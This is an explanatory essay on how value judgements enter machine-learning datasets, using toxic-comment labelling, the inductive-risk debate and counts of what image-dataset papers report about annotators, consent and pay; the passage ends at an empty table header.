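# Whose values are built into machine-learning datasets, and why the choices go unreviewed

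## How a dataset is made and where choices enter

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, voice recordings or online comments, that engineers use to build and test computer models. They run a procedure that adjusts a model until its answers match the answers attached to the examples, so the examples largely determine what the model does, as rules written by programmers do in other software. Somebody has to choose the examples, decide which answers are possible and find people to supply an answer for each example.

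Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) observed in *Bringing the People Back In* that researchers had shown many datasets to be skewed towards white, male and Western people, but had paid far less attention to how and why the datasets were made, and whose values guided the choice of what to collect. Those values can enter at almost any stage, from defining the task to reusing the finished dataset.

### Training data, test data and benchmarks

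Each example in a labelled dataset pairs an input, such as the text of a comment, with a label, such as "toxic". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. Ciston (2025), in a field guide for people who work with datasets, describes training as changing those numbers until the formula's output matches the desired output.

A model that sorts comments is trained roughly as follows. Software turns a comment into numbers, for example by counting the short strings of letters in it. The formula converts these counts into a probability that the comment is toxic, perhaps 0.3. If the label is "toxic", the target is 1, and a penalty measures how far off the model is. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer, which is about 1.2 for a probability of 0.3 and about 0.2 for 0.8. The procedure then shifts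 the formula's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection. The label is the only information the procedure has about whether a comment is toxic, and the opposite label would shift the numbers the other way.

Builders divide a dataset and hold some of it back because a model could score perfectly on comments it has already processed by looking up the answers, as the University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* explains. Ciston compares the model to a student, with training data as the study guide, validation data as practice tests for checking progress, and test data as the final exam. Test data becomes a benchmark when many teams score their models on it. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) sums up the method as ranking models on the test set and letting their builders compete. *The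 Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls benchmarking the dominant way of evaluating models.

The labels in a benchmark serve as the answer key for a research field. Engineers call them ground truth, meaning labels they treat as correct when they train or score a model. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) prefer the term "target labels" because they think such labels are not objective and do not necessarily represent reality.

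### One comment, from definition to reuse

Suppose a newspaper wants software to flag toxic comments for its moderators, and a reader comments on a story about the mayor, "You voted for this clown, so enjoy the potholes." Two older projects show what the newspaper would have to decide. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) labelled discussions among Wikipedia editors for *Ex Machina*. Civil Comments is an archive of remarks that readers left on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Researchers still use a version with toxicity labels for 1.8 million of those remarks, described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

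The newspaper has to define its task. It could ask about personal attacks, as Wulczyn and colleagues did, since Wikipedia has a written policy against them. Or it could borrow the definition published by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, a free service that has scored text for toxicity since 2017. Jigsaw's definition covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable remarks that are likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that the published definition requires both conditions, but the scheme for annotators, the people who supply the labels, accepted either. The pothole comment is rude but would probably not drive many people away, so it is toxic under the annotators' rule and arguably not under the published one.

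The next choice is where the comments come from. The newspaper's own archive resembles the comments that the software will process. A forum with looser rules, such as Gab, would supply far more abuse to learn from. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compiles figures in which human annotators marked 7.6% of a large set of Civil Comments as toxic and 43.3% of a Gab collection as hate speech. The gap reflects more than the difference between the two sites, because the Gab researchers had searched for conversations with hateful keywords and their annotators answered a different question.

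Collecting data from a single source raises a similar conflict. Wulczyn and colleagues drew 37,611 Wikipedia comments at random and found that about 340 of them, or 0.9%, were attacks. This sample represents Wikipedia fairly but gives a model few attacks to learn from. They added 78,126 comments by users whom administrators had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The added comments give a model more examples, but they lean towards the kind of attack that administrators had already chosen to punish.

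Filtering can remove comments before any annotator reads them. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes a project that wanted comments showing qualities such as curiosity and respect. Its team scored Civil Comments with an existing model, kept more of the high-scoring comments, and in later batches dropped comments containing "Trudeau" or "Canada" to limit Canadian politics. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues limited comments scoring above 0.6 on Perspective to 30% of their sample, to spare annotators a stream of abuse. An unfiltered sample would preserve the original mixture, but it would cost more money or cause annotators more distress. Both kinds of filtering use an older model, with its own errors, to help select the new data.

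Choices also enter through the categories. If the only options are toxic and not toxic, annotators must pick one for every comment. The Civil Comments question had four answers, "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", so an annotator unsure about the pothole comment could have chosen "hard to say". *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (2021) uses 44,355 comments on opinion articles in the Canadian newspaper the *Globe and Mail*, labelled under a quite different scheme. Annotators had marked each comment as healthy or unhealthy and could add types such as sarcastic or condescending. The pothole comment has an obvious category in that scheme.

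Instructions can ask annotators for an opinion or tell them to apply a rule. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to groups of 20 people. Annotators asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed with one another 74% of the time on average, compared with 94% for those who followed detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues hold that neither approach is better in itself. Opinions suit a survey of readers' feelings, while a newspaper with a comment policy needs annotators to apply the rule. To choose their wording, Wulczyn and colleagues tried several versions of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible test of clarity, but it also favours questions on which people already think alike.

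The newspaper must also recruit its annotators. Wulczyn and colleagues used an online crowd, gave each person ten test questions and removed anyone who scored below 70%, about 2% of contributors. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the test screened out careless annotators and possibly also those who strongly disagreed with the researchers. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) instead describes one trusted, paid annotator who applied a list of criteria to about 600 comments an hour. That list counted ridicule and sarcasm as personal attacks, so the pothole comment would count as one. Goyal and colleagues recruited separate groups of African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and people who were neither, and found that the groups rated identity-related comments differently.

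Language models can also be annotators. Yue had Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, answer the Civil Comments question, with its original definitions, for 1.25 million comments. Haiku flagged 22% of them as toxic, about three times the share the crowd flagged. Among comments the crowd had called non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it.

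Aggregation means combining several annotators' answers into one label. If four of ten people call the pothole comment toxic, a majority vote produces the label "not toxic", while a label based on the share of votes is 0.4. Wulczyn and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label, and the models trained on shares were slightly better even at predicting the majority's answer. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe a wider shift from treating disagreement as a problem to minimise to treating it as information worth keeping. Paullada and colleagues also report that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, by its original procedure, different thresholds for agreement among annotators produced vastly different datasets.

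Finally, the newspaper may release its work. It could publish every individual vote, which would let others apply a different cut-off, or only the final labels, which are simpler to use and reveal less about the annotators. After that, it cannot control what others use the work for. Hartmann and colleagues traced 223 papers that used Perspective: 83 evaluated it, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to remove text from language models' training data, and 61 used it to grade language models. When the same service both filters the training text and grades the resulting model, the grade cannot be used to find the filter's mistakes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, and Yue expects language models to replace it for measurement.

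### Three complaints under the name of bias

People use "bias" for at least three separate complaints about this process. One is that a sample misrepresents a population. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech first released in 1988, has 630 speakers of American English, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter, 70% were men and 578 were white. Anyone who wants a representative sample of American speech can compare those figures with a census and record more people from underrepresented groups.

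A label can also be wrong by an agreed standard. Haiku labeled the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, though no definition of toxicity in use covers it. A careful second reading corrects the label.

The pothole comment is a harder case because people disagree about the standard itself. It is the only one of the three complaints that is a dispute about values. One moderator may think that mocking voters is ordinary political talk, and another that it gradually drives other commenters away. Both have understood the comment correctly. A larger sample or more diligent annotators would not settle the disagreement, because somebody has to decide which standard the newspaper should apply.

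In practice they are easy to confuse, partly because calling a dataset unrepresentative or wrong assumes that people have already agreed on what it should capture. For example, dropping comments about Canada distorts a dataset meant to describe Civil Comments but may improve one meant for readers elsewhere. Published lists of biases mix the kinds too. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) separates representation bias, which arises in sampling, from measurement bias, which arises when makers choose a poor stand-in, such as arrests for crime. It also lists historical bias, a mismatch between the world as it is and the values that a model is supposed to carry. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) says historical bias occurs when a relevant quantity depends on a sensitive characteristic but in principle should not. Data alone cannot determine whether the quantity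 should depend on that characteristic.

### Whose standard

When a standard is open to dispute, it matters whose it is. It may come from the research field. In the best-known ImageNet benchmark, 118 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, which *Datasets* connects to researchers' interest at the time in telling many similar classes apart. It may also come from the requester, the researcher or company that commissions the labels, writes the definition and marks the annotators' test. Annotators bring their own sense of what counts as an insult, and the people who wrote the comments bring a sense of what is normal to say. AI models that label or filter data have become a fifth source. This case is puzzling because Haiku's sensitivity to "you" looks more like a tendency nobody chose than a considered standard, yet it would shape any dataset that relied on Haiku.

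Positionality is social scientists' term for how a person's social and professional position shapes what they notice and how they judge it. Someone who uses a reclaimed slur affectionately among friends will read a comment containing it differently from someone who has only heard it used as abuse. Dataset makers have positions too, just as annotators do, and some scholars go further and argue that no dataset could be neutral.

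Reflexivity is the practice of examining and stating how one's own position, assumptions and interests shape one's work. Before writing any instructions, the newspaper's project leader might record that they strongly dislike sarcasm after years of moderating comments, and that the newspaper wants fewer complaints from the mayor's office. They could then ask whether either has influenced the draft definition of "toxic". Denton and colleagues want dataset makers to ask themselves such questions before gathering any data, because once a successful dataset supports everyday research, people tend to forget the decisions behind it and treat it as a neutral scientific object.

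## The argument that data cannot be free of values

Scholars who think no dataset can be neutral draw on older debates about science and technology. Some of their arguments concern the observer's position or the history of categories. Another, from statistics, concerns what happens when someone has to answer yes or no without being sure. This argument applies most directly to labels and is the easiest to test.

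### Observers and categories

Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, attacked what she called the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. Many of her examples are images, such as magazine photographs of the outer planets. Technicians reassembled these from digital signals and enhanced the colours, though the results look like plain records of what was there. She argued that every eye or instrument organises the world in its own partial way. In her view, only a partial perspective can be objective, because people who admit they are looking from somewhere can answer for what they see.

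Haraway still thought that some accounts are better than others. She had grown nervous about colleagues who treated scientific facts as just moves in a contest for power, and she wanted to keep "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world". On her view, annotators from different backgrounds may each notice something real in a comment that the others miss, but some may still be wrong.

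Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification in *Sorting Things Out*. Denton and colleagues draw on their work when they describe datasets as infrastructure, which one person can take for granted while another finds it jarring. A researcher who downloads comments sorted into "toxic" and "not toxic" may never think about the categories, but someone whose slang is repeatedly flagged by a model trained on them has good reason to. The political theorist Langdon Winner is associated with the broader claim that technical artefacts can have politics.

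Categories can also change while the object stays the same. Huang and Liem (2022), in *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts*, discuss a portrait whose sitter was described as an "East Indian type" when it entered the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam in 1922. In the 1970s a curator gave it a title containing a racial term. After a public debate in 2015 the museum renamed it "Young Woman with a Fan", and research in the painter's family archives later showed that the sitter was a 12-year-old girl called Isabella. Only the last of these changes came from new information, while the others reflect what cataloguers thought worth mentioning about her.

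Someone who believes in neutral data can still respond with arguments like those Rudner (1953) considered in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. People who said that science involves values usually pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study, or that scientists have preferences. Their opponents replied that choosing a problem happens before the science starts, and that preferences are a fault that good scientists try to keep out of their work. The newspaper could likewise say of its moderation dataset that it chose to study toxicity for its own reasons, but that once it has a definition, applying it is a matter of fact. Rudner found these replies plausible enough that he looked for a value judgement inside the scientific work itself.

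### The cost of a wrong label

Rudner assumed that scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient before accepting that claim, but we would accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, using Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

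A label is a small hypothesis, such as "this comment is harmful". Let p be the probability that it is true. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means flagging a harmless comment, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, which means missing a harmful one. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the comment then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

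p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. For a comment with a probability of 0.3, if each mistake has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.7 for flagging it and 0.3 for leaving it, so the moderator should leave it. If the loss from a miss is 4, the expected loss of leaving it rises to 1.2, so the moderator should flag the same comment on the same evidence.

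The threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, so the newspaper does not need to measure the harm of either one separately. An editor who worries mainly about silencing readers might consider a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to 0.8. A requester who never discusses the matter may still have made this choice by using a majority vote. If we read the share of annotators who call a comment harmful as the probability that it is harmful, a majority vote treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

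Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including the choice of method and the description of evidence. One of her examples is very close to a labelling task. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that they had dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Experts later re-examined the same slides of liver tissue from the female rats, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and once at the request of the paper industry. Douglas compares the number of rats that each group classified as having liver tumours:

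| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | Dow, 1978 | For the EPA, 1980 | For the paper industry, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The seven pathologists who did the 1990 classification did not readily agree, so they voted, and four votes settled the label. Douglas argues that pathologists faced with borderline growths cannot avoid taking a risk. If they wrongly call the growths harmless, regulators may protect the public too little, and if they wrongly call them cancerous, industry may pay for needless regulation. The 1990 result led Maine to relax its rules.

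The difference in tumour rate between dosed and undosed rats also varied with the classification. It might have stayed the same if each pathologist had been equally strict or lenient with every slide. The rate was higher in rats given 10 nanograms than in undosed rats by about 30 percentage points in the first classification, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. Pathologists could also recognise the slides from the two highest doses, because those livers showed other signs of poisoning.

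The comparison shows that experts can label the same material differently enough to affect regulation. The paper industry's sponsorship may have led to the labels the industry wanted, but the 1990 group also used new categories for liver abnormalities that toxicologists had introduced in the 1980s. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the sponsor from the effect of the categories.

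### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will serve one of them badly. Adopting the strictest standard does not help, because it would be too strict for everybody with less at stake. Jeffrey proposed that scientists give both of them the probability and let each weigh the consequences.

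This advice arguably suits datasets better than it suits science in general. Jeffrey admitted that it bears little resemblance to ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. A dataset can easily include a number for each item, such as the share of annotators who called it toxic, instead of a final verdict. A newspaper with a threshold of 0.5 and a support forum for teenagers with a threshold of 0.2 could then use the same dataset. With only majority labels, neither could choose its own threshold. Using shares may not reduce accuracy either, judging by the models that Wulczyn and colleagues trained on them.

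Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Suppose ten annotators labelling the pothole comment all think there is a 0.3 chance that it would drive somebody out of the discussion. The published share of "toxic" labels will be zero if they each use that label only above 0.5, and 100% if they each use a threshold of 0.2. Neither figure is close to 0.3, because the annotators weighed the harm of wrongly calling the comment toxic against the harm of wrongly passing it before answering. Requesters could reduce this problem by asking annotators for a probability.

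The share of annotators who call a comment toxic can also reflect different ideas of toxicity rather than uncertainty. If four of ten call the comment toxic because they have a stricter idea of toxicity, 0.4 measures how common that idea is among the people the newspaper recruited, not the chance that the comment is harmful. Using it as p in the threshold formula would be a mistake unless the newspaper has decided to let its annotators' opinions define harm.

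Philosophers continue to argue about the general case. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original version was flawed, but argues that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply to Brian MacGillivray, who rejects the argument as applied to risk assessment. They concede that his criticisms work against some formulations, but maintain that formal methods cannot resolve some of the trade-offs in research.

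### What a probability leaves in place

Even when a model's probabilities are perfect, somebody has to choose what it predicts. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, examined this choice in a project that some of them were working on. The project's data scientists had collected about 13,000 claims, in 41 languages, with verdicts from 115 fact-checking organisations. About 95% of the claims were labelled "misinformation". The data scientists used these verdicts as ground truth, so they relied on the fact-checkers to judge both what was true and which claims deserved checking. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues do not object to relying on experts, which they call a socially acceptable form of bias, but they want people who build such systems to think about it openly.

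They give the example of the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Western media widely dismissed it for most of 2020, and fact-checkers changed their position in 2021 after growing calls to investigate. During the controversy, Facebook's software labelled as misinformation an article that criticised the World Health Organization, and the company corrected the label after complaints. Publishing the spread of verdicts would probably not have helped much in 2020, when the organisations a dataset maker would have consulted mostly agreed, so a user would have seen near unanimity on a question that was still open.

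The same limitation applies to categories. A user who receives the share of "toxic" votes for each comment can choose any threshold, but cannot tell from the votes which comments were sarcastic or how the annotators would have judged comments that a filter had already removed. Douglas makes a similar point about science, where researchers take risks at early stages that public decision-makers never learn about.

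Jeffrey's defenders could answer that choosing categories and sources is a practical matter that comes before the factual work. Rudner discusses a version of this idea from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who separated the practical choice of a language for describing the world from the factual questions asked within it. Even if this separation holds in philosophy, it does not help someone who downloads a dataset, because the facts in it are already expressed in the maker's categories. Jeffrey's proposal therefore handles aggregation reasonably well, apart from the annotators' private thresholds, but hardly addresses the choice of categories and sources.

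### Values without a fixed conclusion

Anderson (2004) argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that datasets are not all equally corrupt, even if values are unavoidable. She says that values are harmful when they drive an inquiry to a conclusion the researchers have fixed in advance, but that they can also guide researchers to evidence they would otherwise have missed.

Anderson's case study is research on divorce. The clinical psychologist Judith Wallerstein thought of divorce as trauma and loss, while a feminist team led by Abigail Stewart thought of it as both a loss and an opportunity for personal growth. "Trauma" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time. "Toxic" seems to be another. Anderson doesn't object to thick concepts in research, because a researcher can look for trauma and fail to find it. But she faults Wallerstein for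 taking her sample from a clinic, where people who are coping badly are more likely to turn up. Stewart's team took its sample from divorce court records.

The team's own values could also have influenced its results. It found that regular visits from fathers seemed to harm some children, disliked the finding, and kept analysing the data until it discovered that the harm occurred where the parents were still fighting. The team then decided to scrutinise findings it liked just as closely. One was that divorced mothers did better if they worked full-time. When the team re-examined the data, it found that this was true of mothers who had worked before the divorce, but that those who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job.

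Anderson distinguishes a design that reveals only some aspects of its subject, which is inevitable, from one that researchers have rigged to confirm their hypothesis. A dataset limited to political insults is harmlessly selective, provided that nobody mistakes it for a record of all insults. But suppose the newspaper writes a definition of toxicity, dismisses annotators whose test answers differ from its own, and then cites the high agreement among the rest as evidence that the definition is clear. The dismissals largely guaranteed that agreement. The problem would be the same if the newspaper had no political or moral views, and it would call for an ordinary remedy, such as reporting the dismissed annotators' answers.

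### Digits, and the charge of triviality

Some labels are barely open to dispute. If an annotator is 99.9% sure that a handwritten digit is a 7, the threshold formula gives the same label even when one mistake is 900 times as bad as the other. Douglas concedes that considering the consequences of error is of little use when there is virtually no chance of being wrong, just as people sensibly ignore the risk of being hit by a meteorite. She also accepts that in some fields, such as research on beams of atoms, mistakes may have no effect on anyone outside the field.

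The concession covers only the label. Someone still chose whose handwriting to collect, and a model trained only on people who write 1 as a single stroke may misread a 1 with a long upstroke as a 7, which could cost someone money if the digit is on a cheque. But the dataset's makers can find and correct this gap in coverage without settling any deep disagreement about values. It would be odd to call digits and toxicity equally value-laden just because people made choices about both.

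The more damaging objection is that "all data are value-laden" is true but uninformative. If it holds for every possible dataset, it cannot explain why one is worse than another. Some scholars who defend the idea share this worry. Haraway wrote that showing bias in science had "proved too easy", and Anderson complains that a standard argument for value-laden science allows values in without distinguishing good uses from bad.

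A critic who wants to say something informative about a particular dataset has to identify a choice and a realistic alternative, then show what difference the choice made. Suppose the critic objects that the newspaper counted sarcasm as toxic. Annotators could label the same comments under a rule that includes sarcasm and one that excludes it. They should also apply one of the rules twice, because people's answers can vary from day to day, and only a difference larger than that variation would count. If few labels change and the resulting models flag the same comments, the newspaper's view of sarcasm is in the data but hardly matters. If many labels change, mostly on comments by critics of the mayor, the objection is serious.

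Showing whose values are responsible takes further evidence. Published papers can reveal which aims the makers of image datasets chose to state, and experiments can vary the annotators or the instructions that fix a standard. Rudner thought that logic could show that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, but that only the sociology and psychology of science could establish what scientists actually do. The rat liver slides would allow a fairly clean test. Researchers could give them to a new group of pathologists with one set of categories, hide the sponsor's name, and tell a randomly chosen half that missing a cancer is the worse mistake and the other half that a false alarm is. If the two halves then reported different numbers of tumours, the cause would be the weight they gave to each mistake.

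## What authors of image datasets write down and leave out

Researchers who release a dataset usually publish a paper about it, and these papers are the easiest evidence to collect on what the researchers cared about. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna read 114 of them from computer vision, the branch of machine learning that extracts information from images and video. They counted which facts the papers reported, noted which were missing, and inferred from both what the field values. Most of the counts are easy to accept, but the inference is harder because a paper that doesn't mention pay may come from a team that paid its annotators well and did not think readers would care.

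### Sampling and coding

Scheuerman and colleagues began with 50,694 papers from IEEE, the publisher of most of the leading computer vision conferences. They used the papers' keywords to list tasks, such as gender classification or pedestrian detection. For each task, they picked five papers at random, noted which datasets those papers used, and followed references to further datasets. After adding some from an earlier list of face datasets, they had 487 datasets. The subtotals they report for these steps add up to 752, close to the 753 datasets on a list they extended later, so they probably mixed figures from two versions of the list.

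The sample includes the 13 datasets in the pool with more than 4,000 citations, and another 100 chosen in proportion to the pool's mix of subjects. Of these 113 datasets, 47 are of faces, 25 are of bodies, and 41 are of other things, such as objects and scenes. They come from 114 publications, because ImageNet's major papers are counted separately. The datasets date from 1994 to 2020, with an average year of 2011.

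In this kind of research, "coding" means sorting text into categories. For structured coding, the team filled in 95 variables for each dataset, such as whether it contained people and who had labelled it, using the paper, websites, slide decks and the data itself. For thematic coding, which was looser, the team pulled out every statement in which dataset makers implied that something was important or good, described each one briefly, and grouped the descriptions into themes. For example, sentences about avoiding skewed photographs went under "unbiased data", which became one of several "desirable data properties".

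### What the makers reported

| Reported by the makers | Count |
|---|---|
| Human annotation | 63 of 114 publications |
| Who the annotators were | 40 of those 63 |
| Annotators' demographics | 5 of those 63 |
| Whether annotators were paid | 4 of those 63 |
| Age, race, gender or similar details of the people pictured | 41 of 100 datasets containing people |
| An ethics board or its equivalent | 5 of those 100 |
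| Privacy considerations | 5 of those 100 |
| A new algorithm or method | 97 of 114 publications |
| A permanent identifier for the data | 3 of 114 publications |

Where dataset makers did identify their annotators, the largest group was third-party workers, mostly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Makers were much more willing to describe the people in the pictures than the people who labelled the pictures. They evidently knew how to report demographics, but may have considered a data subject's age or race part of the data and an annotator's irrelevant.

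On average, 41% of a paper's paragraphs dealt with the dataset, but most papers were either almost entirely about the data or barely discussed it before moving on to an algorithm. Of the 69 papers that gave a web address for their data, only 46 had one that still worked when Scheuerman and colleagues checked.

### Four trade-offs

From their reading, Scheuerman and colleagues think the field makes four trade-offs, preferring efficiency to care, universality to context, impartiality to positionality, and work on models to work on data.

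Care here means slow and thoughtful decisions about how to collect data and how to treat the people involved. The researchers who built the Stanford Region Labeling Dataset instead reported with some pride that they had used Mechanical Turk "at a total cost of less than $250". Readers can't tell from this total what any worker earned per hour.

The makers of two other datasets also treated privacy as an obstacle. The team behind M3, a collection of biometric data, complained that fingerprints were especially hard to collect because some recruits became "reluctant to provide their fingerprint data due to privacy concerns". The IIITD Plastic Surgery Face Database contains photographs of people before and after surgery. Its makers wrote that privacy made such a database "extremely difficult to prepare", and they scraped the pictures from the web.

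Scheuerman and colleagues discuss these cases together, but the second seems much worse. The M3 recruits could refuse, and some did, which is how consent is supposed to work, even if the refusals annoyed the team. The plastic-surgery team knew that people did not want to share such pictures and found a way to avoid asking them.

CAFE, a set of photographs of children's facial expressions, is the main counterexample. Its makers asked parents for explicit consent, and an ethics board treated the children as a vulnerable group and required an outline of possible harms and benefits. The makers also described their annotators, 100 undergraduates, by gender, average age and ethnicity. Scheuerman and colleagues still suggest that the makers could have paid the annotators and the children, and considered how others might use the data.

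Some papers describe their datasets or software as complete or universal. The paper introducing SUN, a dataset of scenes, calls it the "most complete dataset of scene image categories to date". SUN leaves out accidental views, such as the corner of an office, and keeps places important enough for people to talk about them as distinct places. But which places have names depends on the language and on where its speakers live, and Scheuerman and colleagues found that dataset makers rarely discussed either. Another team called its age-estimation software "universal owing to the diversity and richness of Internet images". Dataset makers mostly used "diversity" to mean variety in lighting, camera angle or type of object.

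Smits and Wevers (2022), in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, reached a compatible conclusion after reading closely about six well-known benchmarks, including ImageNet. They found that makers chose categories largely according to the practical uses they had in mind and the images they could download, and favoured things that a few words describe unambiguously. Some makers were more modest. The makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face-recognition benchmark, wrote that no natural distribution of faces suits every purpose, and the makers of the NOAA Fisheries dataset collected images only for recognising live fish in fisheries.

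Impartiality means trying to remove human influence from the data rather than describing it, as positionality would require. The paper on PASCAL VOC, an object-recognition benchmark, calls the dataset very "unbiased" because it used personal photographs "not taken with a particular purpose in mind". The paper on VAIS, a set of ship images, says the dataset avoided web pictures because people tend to upload the attractive ones. Both papers aim to exclude the photographer's influence, but the first treats ordinary people's photographs as free of it, while the second raises it as a concern in much the same kind of picture. The disagreement rather supports Scheuerman and colleagues' view that no source is free of this influence.

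Their counterexample is the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of members of parliament. Its makers explained how they chose the photographs, acknowledged the limits of using two gender categories, and reported that a board-certified surgical dermatologist had supplied ground-truth labels. They were also the only ones in the sample to connect demographically skewed data with discrimination. Admittedly, a professional qualification makes the labels look more reliable, so it is the easiest part of a standpoint to disclose, and easier than a dislike that all the annotators share.

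The preference for models over data appears both in why makers built datasets and in what they documented. INRIA Pedestrian's makers created it because their new algorithm had achieved "essentially perfect results on the MIT pedestrian test set". The paper on CMU-MultiPIE, a face dataset, lists the 15 cameras and 18 flashes used and even the operating system of the computers that ran them. Scheuerman and colleagues found that such technical detail often far exceeded what makers wrote about labelling. They also note that leading conferences rarely accepted papers about a dataset alone. A maker who cared deeply about data might therefore have added an algorithm to get published, in which case the preference was the reviewers'.

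### From silence to values

The plastic-surgery paper shows a trade-off fairly clearly, because it describes the privacy problem and how its authors got round it. For the 59 papers that used human annotators and did not mention pay, we cannot tell whether the authors rejected fair pay as too expensive, paid it without saying so, or never thought about it.

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) treat limited space, a possible excuse for omissions, as useful evidence, since authors have to make "hard choices about what to emphasize". They read the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences for the qualities that authors treated as desirable in research.

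Performance appeared in 96% of the papers Birhane and colleagues studied, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 15% justified how the work connected to a need in society, and only 2% mentioned possible harms. Most of these were not dataset papers, but efficiency and generalisation are close to two of the values that Scheuerman and colleagues found, so at least those two are probably not specific to one sample. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in the earlier years to 55% in the later ones, which is relevant to whose values these are.

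Space in a paper is limited, so how much of it authors give each topic is a good guide to their priorities. Lack of space is a weak excuse for omissions, at least of annotators' pay, because "we paid annotators $12 an hour" takes less than a line. Scheuerman and colleagues also read websites and slides, where dataset makers had all the room they wanted.

A better defence is that authors write what reviewers expect. Birhane and colleagues accept this, and say that the papers reveal what authors believe their community values. This claim about the field can be true even if many of its members privately care about other things. Scheuerman and colleagues also write about "disciplinary" values, though phrases such as "dataset authors valued efficiency" make their conclusion easy to read as one about individuals.

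What authors mention seems to depend on where they publish. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares papers in data journals with 232 papers from the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS opened in 2021. Authors documented social concerns in 12% of the journal papers and 58% of the NeurIPS papers, and limits on how far the data generalise in 8% and 65%. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), NeurIPS had encouraged authors on the track to use established documentation templates. The two groups work on different subjects, so the venue may not explain the whole gap, but the encouragement probably contributed to it.

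### Newer counts

The age of the sample is a serious limitation. The datasets date from 2011 on average, and most came out before anyone had proposed the documentation templates that reviewers now recommend. If leaving out pay or ethics was a habit of that period, the counts don't reflect current practice.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, made similar counts for language research, covering 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's language model, fill in a standard form for each task. On a test set, its answers matched the agreed answers about as well as human readers' answers matched one another.

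| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
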